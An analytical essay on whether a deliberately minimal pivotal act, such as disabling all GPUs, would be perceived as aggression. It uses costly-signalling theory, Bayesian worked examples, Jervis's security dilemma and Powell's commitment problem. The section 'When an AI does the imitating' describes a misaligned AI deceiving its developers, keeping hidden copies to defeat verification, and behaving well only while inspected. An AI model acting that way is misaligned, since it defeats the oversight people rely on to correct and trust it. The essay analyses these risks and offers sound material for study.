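# Whether a deliberately minimal pivotal act would be perceived as aggression

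## What a minimal pivotal act is and what the dispute is about

A pivotal act is an action that makes a large, lasting, positive difference to whether humanity survives the arrival of advanced AI. The term is used in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Even if one group builds a very capable AI and keeps it under control, other groups will soon build their own, and a single careless group may be enough to kill everyone. The careful group's success therefore does little to protect humanity unless somebody stops the others. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), concluded that the first group to control such an AI must use it to take some decisive step that ends the danger.

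The standard example of a minimal pivotal act is disabling all the world's GPUs, the chips companies use to train AI, and doing nothing else. Governments, companies and individuals own those chips, and the actor would not have asked their permission. An actor able to disable every GPU could presumably do much more. An observer, meaning any government, company or public judging the act from outside, might see it as an attack or the start of a conquest, but might also notice how little the actor had taken. People who have thought about pivotal acts disagree about which reaction is more likely and whether keeping the act small makes any difference.

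### A guarded term

Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of alignment ideas, gives the standard definition: actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The long time span excludes actions that merely help, such as curing cancer or proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The entry compares AI research to dealing from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for fatal. A card that raises the share of red among the remaining aces from 10% to 90% is pivotal. One that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal.

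Alignment researchers once called any event of that size "pivotal", including disasters such as an AI taking over the universe, and then found that they had no clear word for the winning moves. By late 2021, according to Arbital, they had reserved the word for good events that settle a win or make one far more likely. Whether something counts as a pivotal act now depends on how it turns out. An observer watching the chips fail does not yet know the outcome, so a pivotal act could look exactly like a botched or malicious imitation of one.

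Arbital also calls the term "guarded", which means that people should resist stretching it. The entry imagines a funder who offers grants for AI safety and an applicant who would rather write about robotic vehicles putting truck drivers out of work. The applicant can always construct a chain of consequences in which unemployment slows growth, slow growth makes countries hostile, and hostility makes an AI arms race harder to prevent. Even if each link is true, the paper would be only one of thousands of small influences on the outcome. The term is guarded to keep people from using such arguments to present minor work as crucial to human survival.

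People still often use the term loosely. Raemon (2022) complained in *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* that most people had picked up the term from context and were applying it to anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities.) One commenter replied that a delay counts only if somebody also has a way to turn the extra years into a good outcome, or if the delay can last as long as anyone needs. Another wanted to drop the term, arguing that it nudges people towards heroic deeds, whereas engineers make something like a nuclear power plant safe mostly by adding many layers of ordinary protection.

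Many pivotal acts would leave other people's property alone. Arbital's candidates include raising human intelligence well beyond its present limits, and copying about fifty researchers into computers where they could work on alignment at 10,000 times normal speed. The question of aggression comes from another candidate, an AI that prevents all hostile superintelligences from arising. Arbital adds that in the nice case the AI would do this only temporarily and with acceptable collateral damage. A minimal pivotal act is a blocking act of this sort, limited to what will stop dangerous AI projects, with no further aim.

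### The GPU example

In September 2021, Yudkowsky debated the difficulty of AI alignment in a chat channel with Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who was more hopeful about it. In the transcript, Yudkowsky describes a best case in which only a few actors have AGI for somewhere between three months and two years. During that time, somebody has to use an AGI to do something that keeps later arrivals from destroying the world. Yudkowsky wanted the least dangerous and most easily aligned task that would still be strong enough. The example he gave was using microscopic machines, far beyond present engineering, "(only)" to melt all GPUs.

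The idea of a deliberately narrow act owes much to that bracketed "only". In the conversation, though, the word limits the AI's task, and Yudkowsky was not discussing how to reassure foreign governments.

Yudkowsky used the GPU example as a stand-in for another act, which he did not name and considered easier to align an AI for. He was not proposing the GPU act itself, because the machines would have to operate all over the open world, with endless complications, and aligning an AI for that would take far more work than necessary. He chose the example because it requires roughly the same power as the unnamed act and is about as far outside the Overton window, the range of policies that mainstream politics is willing to discuss. He also openly acknowledged that the example let him tell anyone who took offence that he did not actually plan to do it.

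The example appears again in "AGI Ruin" (2022), Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect that AI will kill everyone. He describes burning all GPUs as a mild overestimate of the power a pivotal act requires, denies advocating it, and predicts that every known pivotal act will stay politically unacceptable. He explains that if burning the GPUs took exactly the necessary power, it would be the minimal act and the right answer, and he could no longer disown it.

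The denial matters little to how outsiders would react, because Yudkowsky says the unnamed alternative is also politically unacceptable. A reader who finds the GPU example outrageous therefore has no reason to expect the real candidate to be more acceptable. The denial does mean that the example is a poor guide to details, so showing that GPUs are the wrong target would not refute the argument for a pivotal act.

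### Four senses of "minimal"

An act can be minimal in one respect and enormous in another, and writers on the subject rarely say which respect they mean.

The most obvious way for an act to be minimal is to affect few kinds of target. The GPU example is minimal in this sense, since it affects one type of chip and spares power stations, barracks and parliaments. But it affects every chip of that type in every country, including countries with no significant AI project.

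"Minimal" can also mean that the act does little harm beyond its purpose. Disabling GPUs presumably need not kill anyone, but it would also stop their use in rendering films, running weather models and helping to read medical scans. An act can also be forcible without injuring anyone. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch describes the plan he opposes as shutting down other AGI projects "forcibly (even if nonviolently)". By force he means methods that violate, or threaten to violate, private property or the norms of public communication. The GPU example would be forcible in that sense.

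Duration is harder to judge, because a brief act may have a long effect. Disabling the chips might take an afternoon, but the halt to AI development would have to last until someone had made advanced AI safe, and nobody can say beforehand when that will be. According to the reply under Raemon's post, the pivotal acts that Yudkowsky has described tend to allow for as much delay as is needed. A "temporary" halt would then have no set end date, and observers would have only the word of whoever was responsible for the act that it would end.

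Lastly, an act may be minimal in its political aims, meaning that the actor stops dangerous AI projects but does not go on to replace governments, write laws or settle what the future should value. Nate Soares of MIRI asks for this kind of restraint in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022), where the people who end the danger don't lock in anyone's values, including their own. Observers can count ruined chips and injured people, and can eventually measure how long the effects last, but they have no comparable way to check that the actor lacks further ambitions. Anyone who argues that a small act proves modest intentions therefore has to infer those intentions from the act's measurable effects.

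Yudkowsky uses "minimal" differently from all of these. In *Minimality principle*, a short encyclopedia entry from 2017, he held that the first AGI should carry out the least dangerous plan for keeping the next ones from destroying the world. He measured danger by the thinking that the plan requires of the AI, and expressly not by how few risky-looking physical actions it contains. In the debate with Ngo, he preferred having an AI design tiny machines, though that is dangerous, to having it write AI code or model human psychology in great detail. The GPU example, which he invented and others cite as the model of a narrow act, fails this test, since he rejected it as needlessly hard to align. A plan with spectacular physical effects might pass, yet it might look far from modest from abroad, where nobody can see how much thinking the AI had to do.

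### Hostile, resisted, defeated

People arguing about pivotal acts also tend to conflate whether observers would see the act as hostile, whether they would resist it, and whether their resistance would succeed.

The common prediction that a government would seize the laboratory the next morning is about resistance. It does not show whether officials would think the researchers malevolent, since states often confiscate dangerous things from well-meaning people. A government might fully believe the researchers' explanation and still fight, because it had lost valuable property or because it would not let a private company make such decisions.

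The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. Saying that no army could resist the AI behind a pivotal act addresses only whether the act would succeed. The affected population may still regard the act as plain aggression and submit only because it sees no alternative, so quiet afterwards would be poor evidence that the act had reassured anyone.

Observers will also differ on whether the act is aggression. A rival company, the actor's own government and a foreign nuclear power stand to lose different things and can retaliate in different ways, so a finding that one would be unconcerned does not apply to the others.

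Perceived aggression, then, is an observer's judgement that the actor means to harm or dominate. The legal meaning is different. The UN General Assembly's *Definition of Aggression* (1974), annexed to Resolution 3314, covers armed force by a state against another state's sovereignty, territory or political independence, or in any other way that conflicts with the UN Charter. It doesn't cover a company acting purely on its own account, but it might well cover a state that disabled chips abroad, since the listed acts include the use of "any weapons" against another state's territory. Good motives would be no defence, because Article 5 rules out any justification for aggression, whether political, economic, military or otherwise. Keeping the act small might help a little, because the Security Council may decline to find aggression where an act or its consequences are not grave enough. In a 2008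 legal commentary also titled *Definition of Aggression*, Wilmshurst writes that the Council has rarely if ever used the definition as a guide and that the definition's overall standing in customary law is controversial. In any case, a government can feel attacked without a legal finding of aggression, and a lawful act can frighten it.

### The two positions

People who hope that a narrow pivotal act would not be seen as aggression can point to the actor's restraint. An actor able to disable every GPU on Earth could probably seize much more power, and one who wanted to rule would do so. If the actor disables only the GPUs, observers can see that it passed up this power, and they should conclude that it is not trying to conquer them and that they need not fight.

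The opposing view is that a unilateral act of this kind is a seizure of power whatever its scope. Whoever carries it out has decided alone what everybody else may build, destroyed their property to enforce the decision, and revealed an ability that others cannot defend against. On this view, the others will resist and will prepare for what the actor could do next, whatever it promises. Critch comes close to this view when he warns that the mere intention to carry out such an act would frighten rival companies and speed up the race between them.

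The hopeful position, that observers would take narrow scope as proof of good intent, is harder to attribute to anyone. It appears neither in Arbital's entry nor in the debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky, and Soares does not argue for it either. Yudkowsky expects politics to reject every workable pivotal act, which suggests he is not counting on observers to be reassured. Soares comes closest when he suggests that people competent enough to end the danger would also tend not to want to impose their own values on the future. If he is right, the act would not be a power grab, but a suspicious government might not be able to tell, because Soares is describing the character of the people acting and the government has to judge by what it can observe.

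The signalling claim is therefore a reconstruction from the GPU example, Soares's plea for restraint, and the theory of costly signals, which holds that an action can reveal intent if actors with other intentions would lose too much by copying it. Neither Yudkowsky nor Soares has defended the claim in these writings, so its strength depends on whether an actor who meant to rule really would lose too much by stopping at the GPUs.

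## How a narrow act could show that its author means no harm

A well-meaning author (whoever carries out the act) has reasons to stop at the GPUs. Soares gives the fullest account of these reasons. A power-seeker may also have reasons to stop there.

### Soares's case for restraint

Soares wrote *Don’t leave your fingerprints on the future* in reply to people who ask whether a small group should get so much control over everyone's fate. He largely agrees with them. He thinks a healthy and competent worldwide collaboration would be better at preventing the catastrophe, and that it is morally imperative that a few people not directly decide how the future goes. But no such collaboration exists and he has little faith in committees, so in his view the task falls to whoever is in a position to do it.

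Soares answers by separating two jobs that people tend to treat as one. First, the group ends the acute danger, so that nobody is about to destroy the world with AGI. Then it passes the question of what the future should be like to some process that leaves room for moral growth. Soares asks readers to imagine that the Romans had locked in their morals permanently 2,000 years ago. He thinks it would be just as tragic for a modern company, a nation or even all of present-day humanity to do the same. People racing against a catastrophe decide badly, so lasting decisions should wait until the time pressure has gone. He adds that the wait might be short in calendar time if uploaded humans or aligned AIs do much of the thinking.

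Haydn Belfield, commenting under Soares's essay, disputed the premise that nobody else will step in. He pointed out that states have often concluded arms control agreements in under five years, and said it is too early to call an agreement on AI infeasible. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the essay, expected AI to leave only about a year, perhaps five, in which to act, and thought most of the governance people hope for would take far longer.

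The handover is also less neutral than it sounds, because any process for letting values develop has to settle whose views count and what happens when they conflict, so whoever picks the process influences the result. Soares plays this down, guessing that a future based on his own wishes, after ideal reflection, would differ little from one based on everybody's. The Chinese or Brazilian government would have no reason to trust that guess.

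Observers face a more immediate difficulty, because someone who wants a monopoly on AI also begins by stopping everyone else's projects. The handover distinguishes the author Soares describes from a conqueror, but other governments may have to decide how to respond years before it happens.

### When conduct reveals intent

A conqueror can easily offer reassuring words, so they carry little weight. Yoder (2026) stresses in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that a costly signal must burden a dishonest sender to work, but need not burden an honest one.

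Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, described two ways leaders can send such a signal. They can tie their hands, usually by making a public commitment that voters will punish them for breaking, or they can sink costs by spending money up front that they can't get back, as when they mobilise troops. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands, even though this creates a greater risk of war. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, traces the idea of tied hands to the economist Thomas Schelling, who used game theory in the 1950s to explain how states can make a commitment believable by giving up their freedom to back out.

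Much of this theory concerns leaders who want to prove that they will fight. Proving that one won't is harder, and Yoder gives several reasons. A state whose power is growing has reason to behave well until it is strong, whatever its intentions. Gestures that might prove good intentions, such as cutting an army, leave an honest state exposed, so honest states make only small gestures, which a dishonest state can copy. One action may also fit several motives. Nazi Germany reassured the Allies in the 1930s by claiming that it only wanted to reunite ethnic Germans. Disabling GPUs could likewise come from a wish to save humanity or a wish to be the only one left with advanced AI.

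The closest existing study of the problem, *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), is about states rather than pivotal acts. It examines how the United States, if it were about to gain overwhelming power through AI, could convince its rivals that it would not use that power to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest think sunk costs would do little to convince them. Both a restrained America and an aggressive one would want to avoid a preventive strike, meaning force used against a threat that may arise later. The aggressive one would want to avoid it more, because peace would let it reach a position from which it could dominate everybody. It would therefore bear any sunk cost that a restrained America would bear, and wait.

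Taking little at the start is a sacrifice of this kind. An author who stops at the GPUs today forgoes whatever else it could have taken today, but this doesn't make it any harder to go further next year.

### Kydd's model and what people did with it

The political scientist Andrew Kydd reached a more hopeful conclusion about distrustful states. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), he showed that trustworthy players can reassure each other if they are willing to risk more for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy players are. His 2005 book, *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, sets this out as a two-round game between players who may be in a security dilemma, where steps one side takes for its own safety make others less safe. A benign player would rather cooperate with a cooperative partner than cheat, a hostile player would rather cheat, and neither knows which kind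 the other is.

Whether cooperating in the opening round shows that a player is benign depends on how much that round is worth compared with the final one. Hostile players will cooperate in an opening round worth very little to set up a more profitable betrayal, while benign players will not dare to cooperate in one worth too much. Kydd proved that, however little the players trust each other to begin with, there is a range between these extremes in which benign players cooperate and hostile ones do not.

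In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (2020), Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, nearly all undergraduates, play the game for money. In the final round, a hostile player got $1 for cheating someone who cooperated, 67 cents if both cooperated, 33 cents if both cheated, and nothing for cooperating with someone who cheated. The opening round paid the same sums multiplied by a factor between 0.2 and 2.

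Under these payments, a hostile player who pretends to be benign by cooperating in the opening round gives up 33 cents times the factor, whatever the partner does. In the final round, the player can cheat a benign partner who now trusts them and earn $1, instead of the 33 cents that mutual cheating would bring. If a third of the players are benign, that extra 67 cents is worth about 22 cents on average, so pretending loses money once the factor rises above two-thirds.

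The students loosely followed this logic. Benign players sent fewer than 60% of the cooperative signals when the opening stakes were lowest and nearly 85% when they were highest. They cooperated less often overall than Kydd's model predicts. When initial trust was low, pairs of benign players failed to cooperate in the final round 60–80% of the time, even at the middling stakes that should have suited them best.

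A pivotal act resembles the version of the game in which a hostile player gains by pretending to mean no harm. A power-seeker that stopped at destroying GPUs would accept some delay, but by waiting it might gain control of the whole world. Kydd's remedy is for both sides to take modest risks first and then gradually larger ones. That is hard to apply when one side starts by destroying the other's chips before the other has had a turn.

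### A worked example

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which an observer should change their mind. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that an observer starts out thinking that the author is as likely to be benign as to be seeking power, so the prior probability of a benign author is 0.5. A benign author would act narrowly with probability 0.9. A power-seeker would begin the same way with probability 0.6, since disabling rivals also serves a monopoly. After seeing a narrow act, the observer should put the probability that the author is benign at

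(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 ÷ 0.75 = 0.6.

That is a small change from 0.5. Even if every benign author acted narrowly, the probability that a narrow act came from a benign author would rise only to 0.625.

Now suppose that the author also destroys its own AI hardware. Assume for the moment that any benign author who acts narrowly would do this too, so the probability of seeing both from a benign author stays at 0.9. A power-seeker would do both with a probability of only 0.05, because it would be throwing away the monopoly it was after. The posterior probability that the author is benign is now 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.025), or about 0.95. The whole gain comes from the drop in the probability of imitation from 0.6 to 0.05, so a narrow act is evidence of benign intent only to the extent that a power-seeker would not copy it.

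The assumption about benign authors is generous, since a benign author might want to use its hardware to police the halt or to finish the research that would make AI safe. The table also includes a case in which only 0.3 of benign authors would make the sacrifice, and a suspicious observer who starts with a 0.1 probability that the author is benign.

| What the observer sees | Probability if benign | Probability if power-seeking | Posterior from 0.5 | Posterior from 0.1 |
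|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow act | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Narrow act, own hardware destroyed | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| The same, but most benign authors keep their hardware | 0.3 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.40 |

In the last case, if an author acts narrowly and keeps its hardware, the neutral observer's probability ends up at about 0.52. The observer learns almost nothing, because most authors of either kind would have kept their hardware.

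Taken literally, the GPU example already includes the sacrifice, since "all the world's GPUs" covers the author's own. Sparing the author's own chips would be a different act and would look much more like a bid for monopoly. But the 0.05 depends on the loss of hardware being a real sacrifice. An author whose AI can design microscopic machines may be able to replace a data centre quickly, or may have moved the AI to another kind of chip beforehand. Patell and Guest similarly worry that a sum of money that looks enormous today may be trivial to a country with powerful AI.

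The figure of 0.6 is the least certain in the example, because it depends on what observers could still do to the author. Yoder argues that a state has reason to reassure others only when they could otherwise punish it. A power-seeker that nobody could punish would gain nothing by posing as modest and could take what it wanted. If observers knew the author was in that position, its restraint would be strong evidence of good intentions, which is the best argument for the hopeful view. But a power-seeker that still needed six months to secure its position would have strong reason to pose as modest. On the day the chips fail, observers probably cannot tell which kind of author they face. A year of restraint by an author everybody knows to be unstoppable would be stronger evidence of good intentions than the narrow act, but it would not solve the commitment problem, which is that such a powerful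 actor cannot bind itself for the years after that.

Real people also depart from Bayes' rule. *Quick on the Draw* (Kim 2022) reports a survey experiment that found a negativity bias in a representative sample of Americans. Respondents took another state's aggressive actions as evidence of deep hostility and gave less weight to reassuring signals. In the GPU example, such people would probably give more weight to the destroyed property in every country than to what the author left alone.

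### Limits that both sides can recognise

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) and *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling also studied a problem closer to the idea of a minimal act, namely how enemies who barely talk to each other keep a war limited. He concluded that they settle on boundaries that stand out to both of them, such as a river, a national border or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. One of his examples is poison gas in the Second World War. Both sides can understand "no gas" without discussion, whereas "some gas" leaves open how much, where and against whom. In the Korean War, the United States used no nuclear weapons and kept its ground forces south of the Yalu River, the border with China.

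The GPU example meets this standard well, because a stranger could infer the rule "all GPUs and nothing else" from the damage alone. A more sparing act might disable only the computing clusters that the author judged dangerous. It would destroy far less, but its limits would be harder to recognize, since the owner of an undamaged cluster could not tell whether the rule covered it. An author who wants to look restrained may therefore have to choose between doing less damage and keeping to a limit that everyone can recognize.

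However, a visible line is poor evidence of goodwill. American and Chinese forces observed limits in Korea while killing each other in large numbers. Each side had reason to keep to those limits partly because the other could also break them, but after a pivotal act, observers may have no comparable escalation to threaten. A visible line does help them notice a change in the author's conduct. If the author has targeted only GPUs and a power station then fails, observers know that something has changed.

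Yoder recalls Schelling's point that "stop or I'll shoot" works only if the other person believes that stopping will save them. Disabling the chips implies a threat to anyone who replaces them. A clear limit also makes it easy to understand the implied promise that people who leave advanced AI alone will come to no further harm, though it gives them no new reason to believe that promise.

### Other signals, tested in the same way

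An author could offer other signs of harmless intent besides the act's narrowness. Observers can judge each sign by comparing how many power-seekers would offer it with how many benign authors would.

An actor could promise that, after the act, it will give up the AI that made the act possible. A power-seeker would lose a great deal by really giving it up, but could easily pretend to, because software can be copied. Patell and Guest explain that a rival would have to confirm that the AI systems it knows about lack the ability or inclination to do harm, and also that no others exist, which might mean tracking large amounts of computing power to rule out secret data centres. Even an honest deletion would leave behind the technologies the AI had invented and any successor it had helped to build. A benign actor also has reason to hesitate, since without the AI it may be unable to stop the next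 dangerous project. Giving up the AI would be about as informative as destroying the hardware, but only if somebody could verify it.

Open inspection looks better because it can expose a lie, a risk that only a liar faces. Few power-seekers would let in inspectors who were likely to find a hidden data centre, though most would welcome an inspection that was likely to miss it, since they would then be certified. The signalling literature usually gives a different reason, based on the costs to the sender. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, classes continuing verification of AI systems and accounting for chips in data centres as installment costs, which a sender continues to incur in the future. Patell and Guest object that an aggressor would bear these too, as it would bear sunk costs.

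Current verification methods are immature, and inspectors would have to check models as well as buildings. Anyone who holds a model can cheaply retrain it to drop its refusals, so passing an inspection is weak evidence of how the model will behave a few days later. A benign author might also restrict access for fear that inspectors would learn how to build the dangerous AI, but a power-seeker would give the same reason for the same restrictions.

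A fixed end date is the weakest of these offers and may even count against the author. Announcing one requires the author to give up nothing. Patell and Guest find a related flaw in schemes under which a state deposits assets and gets them back on a set date: the state could wait until it is repaid and attack the next day. An honest author cannot know the right date and may refuse to name one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 0.2 of benign authors would announce a firm date and 0.4 of power-seekers would. An observer who initially put the probability that the author is benign at 0.5 should lower it to 0.33 on hearing the announcement.

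An honest author would more likely tie the end of the halt to a condition and let someone else judge whether the world had met it. *Getting Your Message Across*, a doctoral dissertation on how policymakers judge an adversary's reassurances, gives some reason to expect observers to value this. It argues that cost alone cannot explain which signals policymakers believe, and that they look for leaders who have risked their own position by giving up some control over domestic politics. An author who let an outside body end the halt would give up control in a similar way, and would start Soares's handover early. A power-seeker could safely copy the arrangement only if the body could not enforce its decision, so observers would need to examine what the body has the power to do more than what its charter says.

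None of these offers changes the penalty for attacking later. Public pledges are supposed to increase that penalty through Fearon's mechanism of tied hands, in which leaders who break their word are punished at home. But a company has no voters to punish it, and Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary when the country gained by it. Yoder cites experiments in which such penalties were weaker for assurances than for threats, or absent.

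An actor that gave hostages might have more to lose by breaking its word. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could house many of its AI chips in a jurisdiction over which it has little control and go on using them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if America broke its word. An actor that carried out a pivotal act could likewise place whatever hardware its AI still ran on in such a jurisdiction. To take the machines back by force, it would have to strike the host and its intended victim at the same moment, before the host could react. The scheme fails if the actor can easily replace the machines, or if the gains from conquest are so large that losing the machines hardly matters. Patell and Guest call the scheme speculative and far outside normal national security policy.

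They put more hope in layering several measures, none of them sufficient alone. Bayes' rule supports this only when each measure exposes liars that the others miss. Three signals, each twice as likely to come from a benign author as from a power-seeker, would raise the odds that the author is benign eightfold if power-seekers decided separately whether to send each one. But a power-seeker determined to look harmless will presumably send all three, so together they give the observer little more evidence than one would.

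### When an AI does the imitating

The examples so far assume an AI that does what its owners want. But the act's author might be a misaligned AI, one with goals its developers did not intend. Or the people responsible might be sincere while their AI deceives them. Their honest signals would then mislead observers, who would be learning the intentions of people no longer in charge.

Such an AI could easily copy the narrow act. Like any would-be monopolist, it has an interest in preventing rivals, and it can wait because it does not face elections or old age. The figure of 0.6 in the worked example may therefore be too low for an AI.

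Destroying the hardware would be stronger evidence of harmless intent if the AI ran only on those machines. It would be ending its own existence and any plans that required it, and it could hardly give up more. Giving up the tool would have the same effect, because here the tool is the AI. But an AI with one hidden copy would lose almost nothing by either act, and an observer would have to rule out copies on every surviving computer in the world. An AI with no wish to survive could also sincerely sacrifice itself after building a successor with the same goals.

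Inspection would work less well on an AI author than on human ones. Inspectors can question staff and count chips, but Patell and Guest point out that no one has yet solved the problem of getting AI systems to refuse certain requests reliably. An AI that recognised an inspection could behave well until the inspectors left. Putting its machines under foreign control would restrain it only while it depended on them.

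A fixed end date would only delay a misaligned AI. An aggressor that waits normally runs some risk that its rivals will catch up, but the halt removes that risk while it lasts.

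## Why the power to carry out the act can alarm others

Even an observer who rightly believes everything the actor says about its intentions now knows that somebody can disable chips in every country, including chips kept behind guards and fences. The observer may fear the next use of that ability, whether by the actor or by whoever controls the AI later.

### The prediction that the team would be arrested

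In 2021, a reader of the debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky asked whether a major government or a coalition of governments would back the team that melted the GPUs. If not, the reader expected that as soon as the team acted, the nearest authority would arrest its members, confiscate their AI, and force them to use it for other goals.

Yudkowsky repeated that the GPU example was unrealistic, but he answered the objection anyway. Suppose an AI could make microscopic machines that search the whole Earth for GPU farms and melt them without hurting people or vital infrastructure. He wrote that it would probably not be much harder to tell the machines to melt other things, or to demonstrate credibly that they could. Soldiers who came for the team would presumably risk losing their equipment.

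He did not think this settled the matter, because even if somebody had solved alignment, he could not see how anyone would get into such a position in anything like the current world. He expected that no local government or owner of a big AI lab would knowingly go along with a deliberate pivotal act. But he thought they would be content to keep making an AI more powerful until it destroyed the world, as long as nobody seemed to be doing it on purpose. He called this a "sociological problem" that looked much less impossible than alignment, but he did not know how to solve it.

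He found some political arrangements easier to imagine than a safely aligned AI. For example, Demis Hassabis, head of the AI company DeepMind, might form an isolated team or make an emergency pact with Singapore's government. The reader doubted that Singapore would be enough. Major governments would be tempted to seize the AI and its team, and Singapore would face enormous legal and diplomatic pressure for destroying so much of other people's property. A reply in the thread suggested Singapore would be a less attractive target if its ally could find and melt any objects it chose. The reader also worried that even if somebody miraculously solved alignment, the plan might still fail because nobody had worked on the politics.

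The ability to melt "other things" protects the team, but it undermines the claim that the act is minimal. A team that could destroy only GPUs would have nothing left to threaten once the GPUs were gone. To deter an army, it must be able to destroy what armies use, and it must make sure the army knows that. The act itself would still affect only chips, but the team's safety afterwards would depend on an ability that isn't limited to chips, and governments would have to plan for that ability.

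Observers abroad have reason to worry whether the team defends the AI or gives it up. The team could promise to use the ability only against people who came to seize the AI. A foreign government might find that promise reasonable from another state. From a company, it would mean that the company's own government could no longer enforce its laws there, even if the company never melted anything but chips. If the team instead let the police in, the ability would pass to a government that had taken no part in the original restraint and, according to the reader's prediction, had other uses in mind.

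A tool that worked only on chips would be less alarming if outsiders could confirm that it had no other use. They would still have to consider the AI that designed it, which could presumably design other tools.

### The security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the standard account of the security dilemma, in which one side's protective measures frighten another. Householders seldom face it, because they can bar their windows without alarming law-abiding people. But Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, and such a navy could also raid coasts, stop trade and cut off colonies. Between the wars, the British politician Ramsay MacDonald assured the Japanese that nobody wanted Japan to be insecure. That may well have been true, but the navy still had those capabilities.

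How severe the dilemma is depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether others can tell which one a state is preparing for. Jervis combined these into four possible worlds. The safest is one where defence is easier and everybody can see who is preparing only to defend. In the most dangerous, attack is easier and nobody can tell the two kinds of preparation apart. Even states content with what they have then buy the weapons an aggressor would buy, and any crisis tempts them to strike first. Europe before the First World War came close to this, partly because its leaders believed that attackers had a large advantage.

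The GPU example would leave observers near the most dangerous world. In Jervis's sense, a purely defensive weapon, such as a line of forts, keeps enemies out of one's own territory but cannot enter theirs. Weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive. The author's machines would enter every country, presumably without warning, and defeat whatever protected the chips there. The author could honestly say that it was defending humanity, but it would have used the means an attacker would choose. It would have had no gentler means, because fortifying its own country would not stop a dangerous AI project in another.

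How calmly a government reacts also depends on whether it could survive a mistake. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was safe enough behind the sea to wait until an aggressor's intentions were clear. Austria was surrounded by strong powers and would already be in grave danger by the time it could be sure of an aggressor, so it wanted to regulate everybody's disputes and interfere in its neighbours' politics. If the chips failed, most governments would be in Austria's position. If they gave whoever disabled them the benefit of the doubt and were wrong, they might not get a second chance.

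Whoever carries out the act may mistake others' fear for aggression. In 1949, when a US senator asked about the treaty that created NATO, Secretary of State Dean Acheson answered that any nation claiming to be its target should remember the proverb that the guilty flee "when no man pursueth". Jervis offers this as an example of a failure of empathy. A state that is certain of its own peaceful aims assumes that others are certain of them too, and so takes any objection as proof of aggression. An actor convinced that it had just saved the world might likewise see a government mobilising, conclude that the government was protecting a secret AI project, and act again.

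Jervis was mainly explaining how states that want to keep what they have can end up in needless conflict, and the GPU example differs from that case. The actor has already destroyed other people's property, so the owners have a grievance as well as a fear. A spiral in which each side arms against the other also requires that both can arm, and perhaps nobody could match the actor here.

### Why a sincere promise may not be enough

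Reassurance is still possible in a security dilemma, because much of the problem comes from uncertainty about what the other side wants. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, analyzed conflict without that uncertainty and found that fighting could still be rational.

Powell asked why wars happen, given that war destroys things and some peaceful division of whatever is in dispute would usually leave both sides better off. Many theorists answer that each side misjudges the other's strength or determination. Powell instead assumed that both sides know all the relevant facts but that neither can bind itself to keep a bargain. A government that expects to become weaker may then fight today, because it knows that its opponent will demand more after growing stronger.

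In an example with invented numbers, an author and a government divide something worth 1 each year. Either can start a war, which would permanently destroy a fifth of the value and give the winner the rest. If they fought today, the author would win with probability 0.3, so war is worth 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 a year to the author and 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 to the government. Both would do better with a peaceful division that gave the author 0.4 and the government 0.6.

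Now suppose both know that by next year the author's chance of winning will have risen to 0.9. War will then be worth 0.72 to the author, so it will no longer settle for 0.4, and the government can expect at most 0.28 a year from then on. The government could still get 0.56 by fighting now. The author could offer it all of this year's value as compensation, but that would not make up for its losses over many later years. The government needs a promise about those later years, and the author will have no reason to keep it.

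If both sides care enough about the future, Powell's condition for war in this case is Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the coming rise in the author's chance of winning and d is the fraction of what is at stake that war would destroy. In the example, Δ(1 − d) is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, well above the d of 0.2, and any rise of more than 25 percentage points would have been enough. If war destroyed half, no rise could be large enough. Two sides that fear a very destructive war can therefore stay at peace even when nobody believes the promises.

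Powell showed that the same mechanism operates when states bargain over something that is itself a source of strength, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. Giving it up makes the next demand harder to refuse. Fearon had already found that the two sides need not fight in such cases if each concession changes the balance only slightly, since one side can keep conceding a little at a time. A sudden large change can still lead them to fight. Chips used for advanced AI are plausibly such a source of strength, and the GPU example removes them all at once. By Powell's reasoning, the number of things the act destroys matters less than how far their loss shifts the balance of power, and destroying one type of chip could shift it further than sinking a fleet.

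This argument assumes that the author takes whatever its strength allows. An author that truly wanted only to end dangerous AI projects would not, and a government convinced that the author would always be like that would have no commitment problem to worry about. But the government might reasonably believe only that the author is like that today. Jervis pointed out that leaders cannot bind themselves or their successors, since minds change, new people come to power and new opportunities arise. In the GPU example, the successor might be a new chief executive, a government that has taken over the company, or a thief. Even if the present author were entirely sincere, a 2% chance each year that control passed to someone who would abuse it would add up to about a one in three chance within twenty years.

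Seizing the AI would not remove the danger either. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) complained that theories of this kind explained why states start fighting but not how fighting solves the problem. The same difficulty arises with an AI that can reach anything on Earth. If the United States confiscated it from a company, China would face a United States with the same ability, and an American promise of restraint would have the same weakness.

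Powell's model also helps to distinguish fear from resistance. In the example, a government that learned of the strength of the act's author only after the shift could expect 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 a year from fighting and 0.28 from giving in. It would therefore give in but still have good reason to be afraid.

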